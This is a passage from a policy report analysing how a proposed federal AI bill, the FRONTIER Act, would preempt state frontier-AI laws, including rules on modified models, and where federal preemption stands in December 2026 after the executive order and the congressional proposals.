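| Illinois SB 315 | Displaces the frameworks, reports and yearly audits |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Leaves it in place, because its duties do not concern catastrophic risk |
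| Texas HB 149 | Leaves the ban on intentional discrimination in place |

State attorneys general would keep a role. They could opt in to receive incident reports, and could then sue under the federal act.

The bill would also stop states from closing some of the gaps around modified models. For this purpose, it defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, except a company that is solely a deployer. If the federal definition did not cover the modifier in Case B, California could not require a risk report from that modifier. New York could not bring back its distillation clause to require such reports either. The Under Secretary could not close the gap by regulation, because the bill allows regulations to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it.

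The three areas do not include duties of reasonable care or bans on unsafe releases, which is odd for a bill meant to give developers one standard. A state could therefore argue that it was still free to pass something like SB 1047's rule on derivatives, without the reports and audits, even though that rule would burden developers much more than a transparency report. Developers would answer that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, and they might well succeed, but the bill's text doesn't settle the question.

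The June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the three frontier laws most, but noted that many state laws mix the two stages. Colorado's law, for example, sets duties towards job applicants that concern use, but also requires a tool's developer to describe the training data. The July bill mostly avoids the problem of mixed laws because what it blocks depends on the subject of the duty.

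### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute displaces any of these laws yet. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) presented it as a blow to California in particular.

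The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It can lead to lawsuits and pressure states, but it cannot repeal a state statute. To block a statute, a court would have to find that it violated the Constitution or conflicted with valid federal law. The privacy group EPIC makes a similar argument about presidents and agencies in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order has not deterred states much. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI.

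For now, then, a company can't ignore any of these state laws because of the executive order.

The White House has also asked Congress for a national framework. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but let them enforce laws of general applicability. The three frontier laws would be the obvious candidates for preemption. Colorado's law would be harder to classify because it covers decisions affecting consumers but applies specifically to automated tools.

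The FRONTIER Act's wording may change before Congress votes on it. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they will have another chance to specify whether a modifier must count the original developer's computing.
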